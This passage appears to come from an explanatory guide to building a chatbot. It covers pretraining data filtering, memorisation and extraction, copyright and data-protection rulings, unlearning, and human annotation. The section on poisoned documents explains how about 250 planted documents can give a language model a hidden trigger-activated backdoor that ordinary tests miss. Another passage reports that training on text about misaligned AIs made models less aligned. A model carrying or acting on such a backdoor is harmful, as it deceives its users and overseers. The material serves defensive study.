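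It's hard to know how far the result carries over to a large commercial model. The fictional developer's model has ten times as many parameters as the models in the study and is trained on 27 times as much text, and the study's models had no later training as assistants. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest effect at Anthropic from filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter cut the model's margin over random guessing by 33 percent and preserved its useful abilities. On a four-choice test, that would lower a score from 40 percent to 35.

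Filtering works less well on offensive or generally harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which filtering such text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, a developer can use a filter to keep a chatbot from learning some virology, but will have to train it to behave well at a later stage.

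### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking is harder to filter than virology because it draws on ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to filter it in October 2026, before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up its later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

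Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per task. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

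This is good evidence that the removed material mattered, and few developers publish the same test with and without a filter. But the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The model evidently got most of its hacking skill from something else, probably general coding, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product.

The result is weaker evidence about the effects of filtering a corpus from the beginning. Moonshot's Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the company apparently made its cuts after the main pretraining run. It also removed the midtraining material and the reinforcement learning tasks together, so these scores can't show which removal mattered more.

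Moonshot had a limited aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. A model can meet a standard set relative to other models and still be very useful to a criminal.

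### Alternatives to deleting text

Removing a capability from a finished model would be much cheaper than repeating pretraining, but so far it works poorly. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that existing methods performed poorly whenever the unwanted knowledge and useful skills shared the same weights, and concludes that developers can't yet rely on these methods to argue that an open-weight model is safe. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours filtering for a similar reason, though it notes that filters are hard to get right for text with both good and bad uses. It proposes filtering individual tokens, so that developers needn't discard a useful paper because of one passage. The developer could also train the missing material back in later at reasonable cost, while an outsider would find that expensive.

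Other researchers keep the hazardous text but control where the model stores the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling as the main difficulty with filtering. Its method steers hazardous knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training, and engineers then remove those weights. Hazardous knowledge from unlabelled documents tends to collect in those weights too. An earlier method of this type still worked when engineers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

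*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) focuses more on cost. With ordinary filtering, a developer that wanted both a public model and a less filtered one for vaccine researchers would have to pay for pretraining twice. The paper's method uses removable modules to produce both from a single run, and its results come close to the filtered model's.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes further and leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. It puts a marker before each hazardous sentence in the training text and trains the model to refuse requests for such material. The more of the subject the model retained, the more precise its refusals became. This method could suit the pharmacy chain, whose customers ask legitimate questions about poisons. It seems a poor choice for an open-weight model, since anyone who can undo the refusals can get the knowledge.

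*Position* (2026) argues that a developer or a government can also use filtering techniques to suppress information it dislikes, and that someone who filters a public dataset affects every model later trained on it, possibly without the knowledge of those models' developers. A developer could make such filtering easier to spot by publishing which subjects it filtered and how many documents it removed for each.

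### Poisoned documents

Some people may write web pages specifically to change how a model behaves. Deliberately planting such text in training data is called poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus. At 0.1 percent, that would be 15 billion of the fictional developer's tokens, which seems difficult to plant.

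Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly affects whether an attack works. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens. One hundred documents were not enough. The team saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

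The researchers chose a fairly harmless behaviour for these pretraining runs, in which the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Ordinary tests could easily miss a backdoor like this, because testers don't know the trigger. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. The study doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a model with 70 billion parameters, or that a more dangerous backdoor would survive all the later stages. It also assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the training data, so it doesn't estimate how many a developer's filters would stop.

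Still, no developer can count on catching all 250 poisoned documents among 12 billion. It has a better chance if it keeps records of where its text came from, who could edit each source and when its crawler copied the text. Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker can disguise poisoned data by altering these records, and that very detailed records can reveal sensitive information about a company's systems. The developer should therefore store them where the people who prepare the data can't rewrite them, and limit who can read them.

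### Checks during the run

A supervisor can check for problems during pretraining by monitoring the loss, which should fall quickly at first and then slowly. A sudden jump may mean corrupt text, a faulty chip or unsuitable settings. Engineers also measure the loss on text they have kept out of training. If that loss stops falling while the loss on the training text continues to drop, the model may be memorizing repeated passages. But the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so it won't reveal 250 poisoned documents or a small body of weapons research.

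The supervisor should also compare the fingerprints of the files the model actually reads with those on the approved list. This catches the common mistake of building a filtered dataset and then training on the unfiltered one. Developers can also test checkpoints for hazardous knowledge during training. O'Brien and colleagues kept a checkpoint from just before the last 50 billion tokens, when they switched to more specialised text, so the two phases can be examined separately. If the fictional developer tests a checkpoint after 3 trillion tokens and finds that its filter has failed, it has spent about $2.6 million, a fifth of the full cost. Somebody must have the authority to stop the run at that point, and should know beforehand which test score would require it.

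These tests work for knowledge because a base model can already choose between answers to a factual question, but they are much less informative about conduct. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a dangerous request with instructions or with a refusal, depending on what the prompt resembles. Later training greatly changes how the model responds. Kimi K3 and the uncut version of K3.1 Pro came from the same base, by Maier's account, yet one solved a third of the hacking tasks and the other nine-tenths, so no test of the base model alone could have given both figures.

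Some of a model's conduct does seem to come from the corpus, though. On the forum LessWrong, O'Brien summarises experiments in which models pretrained on text about misaligned AIs (systems that act against their makers' intentions) became less aligned themselves. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect, and both effects lasted through later training. To find out whether its own corpus has such an effect, the fictional developer would have to train a second model on different text and put both through the later stages. Each run costs $13 million, so it would probably try this on much smaller models and hope the result holds for the large one.

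## Checking what the model has memorised

After pretraining, the fictional developer should find out how much of the corpus its base model can repeat. A model can store some passages almost perfectly, though it can't store the whole corpus, because 15 trillion tokens of English take up about 60 terabytes and 70 billion weights, at the usual two bytes each, take up only 0.14 terabytes. Authors may argue that a model that has stored passages from their books is an illegal copy of them, and people whose private details were on a crawled page may also have a complaint.

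### How a passage gets into the weights

Training on a text once usually leaves little trace in the weights, because training on billions of other passages changes them in other ways. But a song lyric posted on 2,000 websites gets 2,000 passes. In 2022, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. Carlini and colleagues found the same year that larger models memorise more, and that longer prompts lead models to reproduce more of the memorised text.

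Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorisation, but only where the copies look alike. Passages from a famous novel also appear in reviews, fan sites and study guides, which fingerprinting will not match to the book. Distinctive text can be memorised even when it is rare, because the corpus may contain only one way to continue it. An unusual surname followed by "can be reached on" may lead to a single phone number, while "take with" has thousands of continuations.

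### Measuring extraction

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. The usual test takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50, and asks how likely it is to produce the other 50 exactly. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Small differences per token become enormous over a whole passage.

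| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | About 70,000 |

For comparison, the loss of 2.00 in the earlier "take with food" example corresponds to a probability of $e^{-100}$ over 50 tokens, practically zero. A model that reproduces a long passage even once in a thousand attempts has almost certainly memorised it. The tester can run the model over the passage once to get all 50 probabilities, instead of making those attempts.

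In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The team started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent.

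Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the same size as the fictional developer's model, had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the book. Experts in *Kadrey* could get only about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama, but those were different and mostly less famous books, so the findings are consistent. This variation between books makes class actions harder, as Cooper and colleagues point out, because an author whose book the model has memorised has a different case from one whose book it hasn't.

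Counting only exact matches understates how much a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts versions that differ from the original by a few small edits. For one passage, the probability of an exact match was zero, but that of a version within five edits was 86 percent. In one set of results for *The Great Gatsby*, the extraction rate rose sharply with model size, from 1.21 percent for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to 20.91 percent for the version with 70 billion. None of the Llama 2 models had memorised much of *Orlando*.

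Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't read their token probabilities and the companies add safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) still recovered two entire books, again *Harry Potter* and *1984*, nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers tried fourteen books on four companies' models, and usually got part of the first chapter before the output stopped matching the book. The study can't rank the companies because it tested so few books, with only one run in most cases.

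The fictional developer has the weights and can run the more exact test cheaply. Testing 200,000 novels as short as *The Great Gatsby* would take about 1.2 percent of the computation used for pretraining, or some $160,000. The developer should test the base model as well as the finished chatbot, because a model trained to answer questions may recite a book less often even though its weights still contain the book.

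### The Munich ruling against OpenAI

Two European courts gave opposite answers, within a week of each other in November 2025, on whether a model that can recite a song is itself a copy of the song.

The collecting society GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI in Munich over lyrics by nine well-known German artists. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts, and the judges thought the texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. They concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025), and that this finding did not require an explanation of exactly how memorisation works. European law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that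 courts had already applied this right to compressed files and thumbnails, so the judges saw no reason to treat weights differently from bits on a hard drive.

OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), the court agreed that the exception covered assembling the dataset, but not what happened afterwards. Mining extracts information about a text, whereas a model that stores the lyrics has kept the text itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as still permitting training that doesn't lead to memorisation. That permission is of limited use to developers who can find out what the model has stored only after training it.

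The judges also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the outputs. They ordered the company to stop infringing, disclose information and pay damages. The ruling was open to appeal. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the court for relying on a selection of screenshots to decide what was in the model. Token probabilities for each lyric would have been much better evidence, and OpenAI could have calculated them.

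### The London ruling for Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then had to rely on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model's weights were such a copy because making them in Britain would have infringed its rights, whether or not they contained any photographs.

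The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes the judge as saying that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that this was so even though the model's pictures might be nearly identical to its training images.

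The rulings differ partly because the courts had different questions to decide. GEMA showed the Munich judges particular lyrics coming out of the model and asked whether the model reproduced them. Getty's argument didn't depend on any photograph being stored, so the English judge had less reason to look for a memorised one. The courts also disagree about the law. In Munich it was enough that someone could make the lyrics reappear with suitable tools, while the English judge looked at what the weights themselves contain. On her approach, even the Llama model that can output memorised text from *Harry Potter* might not count as an infringing copy, although a claimant with Cooper's measurements would have a much stronger case than Getty had.

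Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending. Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that even if Getty wins, a company might avoid the effect of the ruling by offering only a web version of its model. British users download one version of Stability's model, but the web version runs on servers abroad, so offering only that version might not involve importing anything.

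The Munich court went further in a 2026 case between GEMA and the music generator Suno, comparing a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original and still counts as a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges also considered academic research on extraction.

### Like Company v. Google, and the American position

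The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states, but it probably won't in its first generative AI case. The Hungarian web publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of the publisher's articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges to refuse to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

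His advice concentrates on articles that the chatbot fetches from the web while answering. Reusing them may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot bypassed a paywall, or if its answer keeps so much of the original expression that nobody needs to read the article. This has little to do with memorisation, since a chatbot can quote a fetched article that was never in its training data. The advice doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

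Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that no American court has decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. They expect judges to find a copy only where someone can easily extract the work from the model. They dislike this result as policy but think it is the most likely one under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta, in several of these disputes, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

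Such a test needs a threshold, and the one used in research is too low for this purpose. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1 percent to show that memorisation had occurred, and they say the practical risk may be small if a passage takes thousands of prompts to produce. A judge might reasonably treat a lyric that appears in two out of three attempts differently from one that appears once in a thousand attempts.

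### Personal data in the weights

Suppose the corpus includes a forum post in which a woman gives her name, phone number and diagnosis. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, so it applied when the developer collected her post. It also applies to the finished model unless the model is anonymous.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only relationships between them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, declined to adopt such a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. Under the opinion, each model is assessed individually and counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from its weights and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries,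 even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should look at how the developer selected and cleaned the training data and how well the model resisted extraction attempts.

A developer can't show this with the book test alone. A phone number may take up ten tokens, and if the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the full number appears about 11 percent of the time. A 50-token passage with the same probability per token would count as not extracted. The model may also reveal the diagnosis in different words, which could matter a great deal to the woman even if it might not matter to a copyright judge. In 2023 researchers led by Milad Nasr spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data, some with real people's contact details. That makes it hard to argue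 that extraction takes an unreasonable amount of effort.

If the GDPR applies, the developer needs a legal basis, and for a web corpus it will usually claim a legitimate interest. The Board's opinion sets out three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, so the developer should consider whether it could achieve the same with less personal data.
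3. The interest must outweigh the effects on the people concerned. That depends partly on whether they could have expected this use, and on safeguards such as a chance to object before training.

For the woman's diagnosis this isn't enough, because the GDPR restricts health data further, and the Board left those rules out of its opinion.

The higher regional court in Cologne applied the legitimate interest test in May 2025, when it refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and had given users a workable way to object. It reached this view after a quick review in urgent proceedings, so the decision is weak authority for training in general. The fictional developer would also find it difficult to rely on, because Meta could notify its own users, while a company that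 crawls a forum usually cannot contact the people who wrote there.

Under the Board's opinion, the pharmacy chain, as deployer, should also make an appropriate check on whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build the model. If the model is anonymous, the developer's earlier breach shouldn't make the chain's use of the model unlawful, though the developer can still face a penalty.

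### Filters and unlearning

The easiest remedy is an output filter, a program that compares each answer with a list of protected passages and blocks matches. The developer can add one in days, but must keep the passages, or fingerprints of them, to check against. A filter that looks only for exact matches would miss lightly edited versions. Filters for personal data can be clumsier still, because blocking a name affects everyone who has it. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had once falsely described as a convicted criminal.

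An output filter also does not change the weights. It might satisfy an American judge who asks how easily users can extract a book's text, but the copy stored in the weights would still infringe in Munich. Anyone who downloads open weights can run them without the filter.

Unlearning changes the weights through further training. In a simple version, the developer minimises

$$L_{\text{keep}}-\lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

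where $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the loss on ordinary text, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the text to be removed, and $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. The model becomes worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at the rest. If $\lambda$ is too high, it becomes worse at everything.

A model may still retain a passage it no longer recites. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues took models trained to forget specific material and rounded their weights to four bits, a common way to save memory. With forgetting methods designed to protect the model's general abilities, 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge remained before rounding and 83 percent after it. These methods had changed the weights so little that many rounded to the same values as the original weights. A customer who rounds the weights to run the model on a cheaper chip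 could therefore undo the removal by accident.

Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), had models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the other facts. They could not have worked these out from the facts used in retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights. Anyone who wants to tell the woman on the forum that her diagnosis is gone should probably run both tests first.

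### Retraining and deletion orders

Retraining without the disputed text is still the only sure method, and would cost the fictional developer about $13 million, plus the cost of the later stages. Good records may reduce that cost. If the developer can tell from its logs that her post was first used in training after 9 trillion tokens, it can restart from a checkpoint saved just before then and repeat only the last 6 trillion, for about $5.2 million. This won't help much with a famous novel, which will have appeared in the training data in some form from the first days. For a single request, most developers would presumably filter the chatbot's answers now and leave the text out of the next model's training data.

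A court or regulator may be able to order a company to destroy a model. American copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, such as printing plates. An author could therefore try to have a model destroyed without proving that the weights are a copy. The settlement in *Bartz* required only the destruction of files. European data protection authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data and, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate.

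There is precedent with smaller models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum kept those models on its own systems. If the fictional developer had published its weights, thousands of people could have copies by the time a judge ruled, and an order against the developer wouldn't bind them. Even if the weights were private, the judge would have to decide whether the order covers the pharmacy chain's fine-tuned version, which contains nearly everything the original had memorised.

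## Collecting human demonstrations and rankings

The fictional developer orders 20,000 demonstrations and 250,000 comparisons from its vendor to turn its base model into a chatbot. At five minutes each, the comparisons alone would take about 21,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people.

### From the instructions to the finished data

The developer first writes guidelines for the annotators. These have to explain what to do when good qualities conflict, because annotators told only to prefer "helpful and harmless" answers won't know whether the chatbot should name a dose. A more useful rule would be that the chatbot should name the dose on the leaflet if the user has given the patient's age, and otherwise ask for the age. Annotators will soon find cases that the rule doesn't cover, so the developer will revise the guidelines. The developer should record which version applied to each comparison,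 partly because the guidelines may become evidence in an injury suit.

The developer next needs prompts. Annotators can invent them, or the developer can take them from people who used an earlier model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly used prompts from real users, after filtering out personal information. Real prompts are messier and more varied than invented ones, but the users who wrote them may not expect a stranger to read them. The choice of prompts also limits what the chatbot can learn. If only 200 of the 250,000 comparisons concern children's medicines, a few careless annotators could determine how the chatbot handles that subject.

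The vendor then tests applicants on comparisons that the developer's staff have already judged. Those who pass practise on more examples and read corrections before they start work. To produce a demonstration, an annotator writes an answer to a prompt and a second annotator reviews it. For a comparison, the model generates two answers, and the software shuffles their order in case people favour whichever comes first. An annotator may also rank four answers at once, which yields six comparisons for the reward model.

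Finally, the vendor delivers the data. Each comparison should come with a code number for the annotator, the version of the guidelines, the model checkpoint that generated the answers, and the original choice if somebody later changed it. If the vendor delivers only the majority choice for each prompt, the developer can't find out whether the preference for named doses came from most of the annotators or from two who labeled a large share of the comparisons.

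### Training on demonstrations

The developer uses the demonstrations first, in supervised fine-tuning. The training program joins each prompt to its answer and inserts markers to show where each begins. The model reads the whole sequence, but the loss covers only the answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $A$ is the set of token positions in the answer, and $|A|$ is their number. If the prompt has 30 tokens and the answer has 50, the loss is the average over those 50. Training therefore makes the answer more likely after that question, but doesn't teach the model to write questions. Engineers usually go through the training set only a few times and make small changes to the weights, so that the model keeps what it learned in pretraining.

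The formula gives every token of the answer the same weight, so a demonstration with one wrong digit in the dose trains the model almost exactly as the correct one would, except that it teaches the wrong dose. Reviewers who read for tone and grammar can easily miss the error. Accurate demonstrations can also do harm. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it hadn't learned in pretraining made it more likely to answer other questions wrongly. One explanation is that this fine-tuning trains the model to answer confidently even when it hasn't learned the answer. A pharmacist who writes demonstrations about obscure drug interactions should probably include some in which the right answer is to look up the interaction.

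Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only one good reply to each prompt, so the model gets no information about which of two fluent replies is worse. Human comparisons provide that information, and most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

### Agreement and audits

To check the comparisons, the vendor gives some of them to two annotators. Suppose two annotators agree on 75 percent. That sounds respectable, but two people choosing at random would agree on half. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

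$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.5$$

The fictional vendor's annotators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. That would be normal for this work, since InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, for a kappa of about 0.46.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label is rare. If two annotators each mark 5 percent of answers as breaking a rule, they would agree on 90.5 percent of answers by chance. A vendor could truthfully advertise 92 percent agreement on that task even though kappa is only 0.16.

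Annotators may disagree because some are careless, because the guidelines are vague, or because reasonable people want different things from a chatbot, and the developer can't tell which from kappa alone. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the rankings are right, since annotators who all trust a confident answer will agree on it even when it gives the wrong dose of a drug.

The developer therefore needs an audit by someone who knows the right answers. Suppose the guidelines forbid ranking an answer first if its dose exceeds the maximum on the leaflet, and 1 percent of all labels break this rule. The probability that a random sample of 300 contains at least one of them is

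$$1-0.99^{300}\approx0.95$$

So if the auditor finds none, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. But 1 percent of 250,000 is 2,500 comparisons, easily enough to teach the reward model something dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. At a true rate of 1 percent, an auditor who misses half of them has only a 78 percent chance of finding one, and would need a sample of about 600 for a 95 percent chance.

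A random sample also includes few comparisons about any uncommon topic. If medicines make up 2 percent of the comparisons, only about six of the 300 will concern them. The developer, rather than the vendor, should draw a separate sample of 300 from the 5,000 comparisons about medicines.

### From crowdworkers to experts and AI judges

About 40 contractors did the annotation for InstructGPT in 2022, and few of their tasks needed professional training. Developers have since found that ratings from non-specialists produce chatbots that sound clever but aren't dependable enough for skilled work. The Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) explains that programming was an exception because a computer can test whether code runs, while no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals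 billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work.

Much of this business goes through Mercor, which began as a recruitment company and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. It claims that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One of them, a former journalist whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, joined several hundred people who were writing questions and ideal answers, and listing what made each answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. The project stopped without warning two days after she started.

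bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who now do this work. Their pay varies enormously. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) compares a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

AI judges have taken over much of the ranking, as they did for Apertus 1.5. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, people write principles and a language model uses them to choose between answers. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that early studies found AI rankings much cheaper than human ones and about as good or better on benchmarks. Developers still need people to write the principles. They also need expert labels to check the judge model against, because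 it may share the mistakes of the model it judges.

### Who answers for a contested ranking

Training on human rankings is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that developers who use it rarely decide what their annotators' judgements are for, and distinguishes three possible roles.

Annotators may be an *extension* of the developer, applying its judgement to cases its staff have no time for. They may supply *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, so their choices count because of who they are, somewhat as a legislature's do. Each role calls for different working methods.

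| Annotators' role | Whom to choose | Is agreement between annotators a good check? | When to overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Yes, along with agreement with the developer's own labels | Whenever the developer disagrees |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Yes | When there is stronger evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | No, because disagreement is part of the finding | When there is stronger evidence of those views |
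| Authority | A random, representative group | No, because its members may legitimately disagree | Not merely because the developer disagrees |

The InstructGPT researchers openly used their annotators as an extension of themselves. In a passage Coyne quotes, they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement, which better fits the role of annotators as evidence.

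A hypothetical example shows how each role would settle a disputed prompt. A parent writes that her six-year-old has a fever and asks how much ibuprofen to give. Answer A names a dose, while Answer B asks for the child's weight and suggests calling a pharmacist. Seven of eleven annotators prefer A.

If the annotators are an extension of the developer, the developer's medical lead can read the prompt, decide that the chatbot should ask about weight first, and record B as the winner. The seven annotators were predicting the developer's view, not voting, and they predicted it wrongly. The developer alone is responsible for the ranking.

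If the annotators' votes are used as evidence of whether A's dose is safe, the count is useful only to the extent that the annotators can judge safety. When eleven independent people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. But laypeople may favor the answer that sounds more confident. If each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding annotators makes it even less likely to be right. The developer should ask pharmacists instead. The pharmacists would then be responsible for the quality of their advice, and the developer would be responsible for choosing them and for how it used the advice.

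Authority matters if people agree that the dose is correct but disagree about whether a chatbot should give doses for children at all. Some parents want help at three in the morning, and others would rather avoid the risk. The developer could ask a representative group of the public to decide and promise to follow the result. The group would share responsibility for the policy, and the developer would be responsible for the decision to delegate it. The vendor's eleven annotators can't serve as that group. Nobody chose them to represent the public, and the vendor hired them partly because they agreed with the developer.

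Coyne recommends splitting such tasks so that one group judges whether the dose is correct and another judges the policy or the tone. This costs more, and somebody must still decide how to weigh the judgements when they conflict. The extra expense is worthwhile for medical prompts, because an investigator could not tell from a single label for "the better answer" whether the annotators got the dose wrong or disliked the policy.

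The paper also warns against what it calls responsibility laundering. A company might tell the public that independent experts or ordinary people shaped its chatbot, although it had screened them for agreement and corrected them when they differed. The screening test and the record of changed labels would be evidence of this. Even a developer that does share moral responsibility with its annotators keeps its legal liability. The parent's claim would concern the chatbot's answer, and a court is unlikely to excuse the developer because seven annotators preferred that answer.

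### Employment status and pay

Annotators can also have legal claims of their own, most commonly over their employment status. Vendors often hire them as independent contractors, who in California have no right to the minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. A company that sells training data will struggle to prove the second about the people who produce that data, even if they signed contracts as independent contractors.

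Steve McKinney sued Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, on this basis in December 2024. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports his allegation that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment for tasks that ran past its time limits. He also alleged that it took regular screenshots of workers' computers. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* reports that a San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, sees the payment as a sign of how hard the California test is to pass. But the settlement doesn't decide whether these annotators were employees, so other vendors can still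 contest the point.

The law firm that sued Scale brought a similar case against its rival Surge AI in 2025. According to Dzieza in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, the two main allegations are that Surge tightly controlled how and when its contractors worked, and that it didn't pay them for the extensive training and tests they had to complete before joining a project.

These cases create a dilemma, because the detailed guidelines, screening tests, hidden checks and daily corrections that improve the data are also evidence of control. A developer that treats annotators as an extension of itself will produce the most evidence of this kind. Having the vendor employ annotators and pay for their training would be wiser than loosening the checks. Poor working conditions can also damage the data. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group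 TechEquity, has chapter headings on unclear evaluation, time pressure and inadequate training, any of which could make annotators' comparisons less reliable.

### Disturbing material

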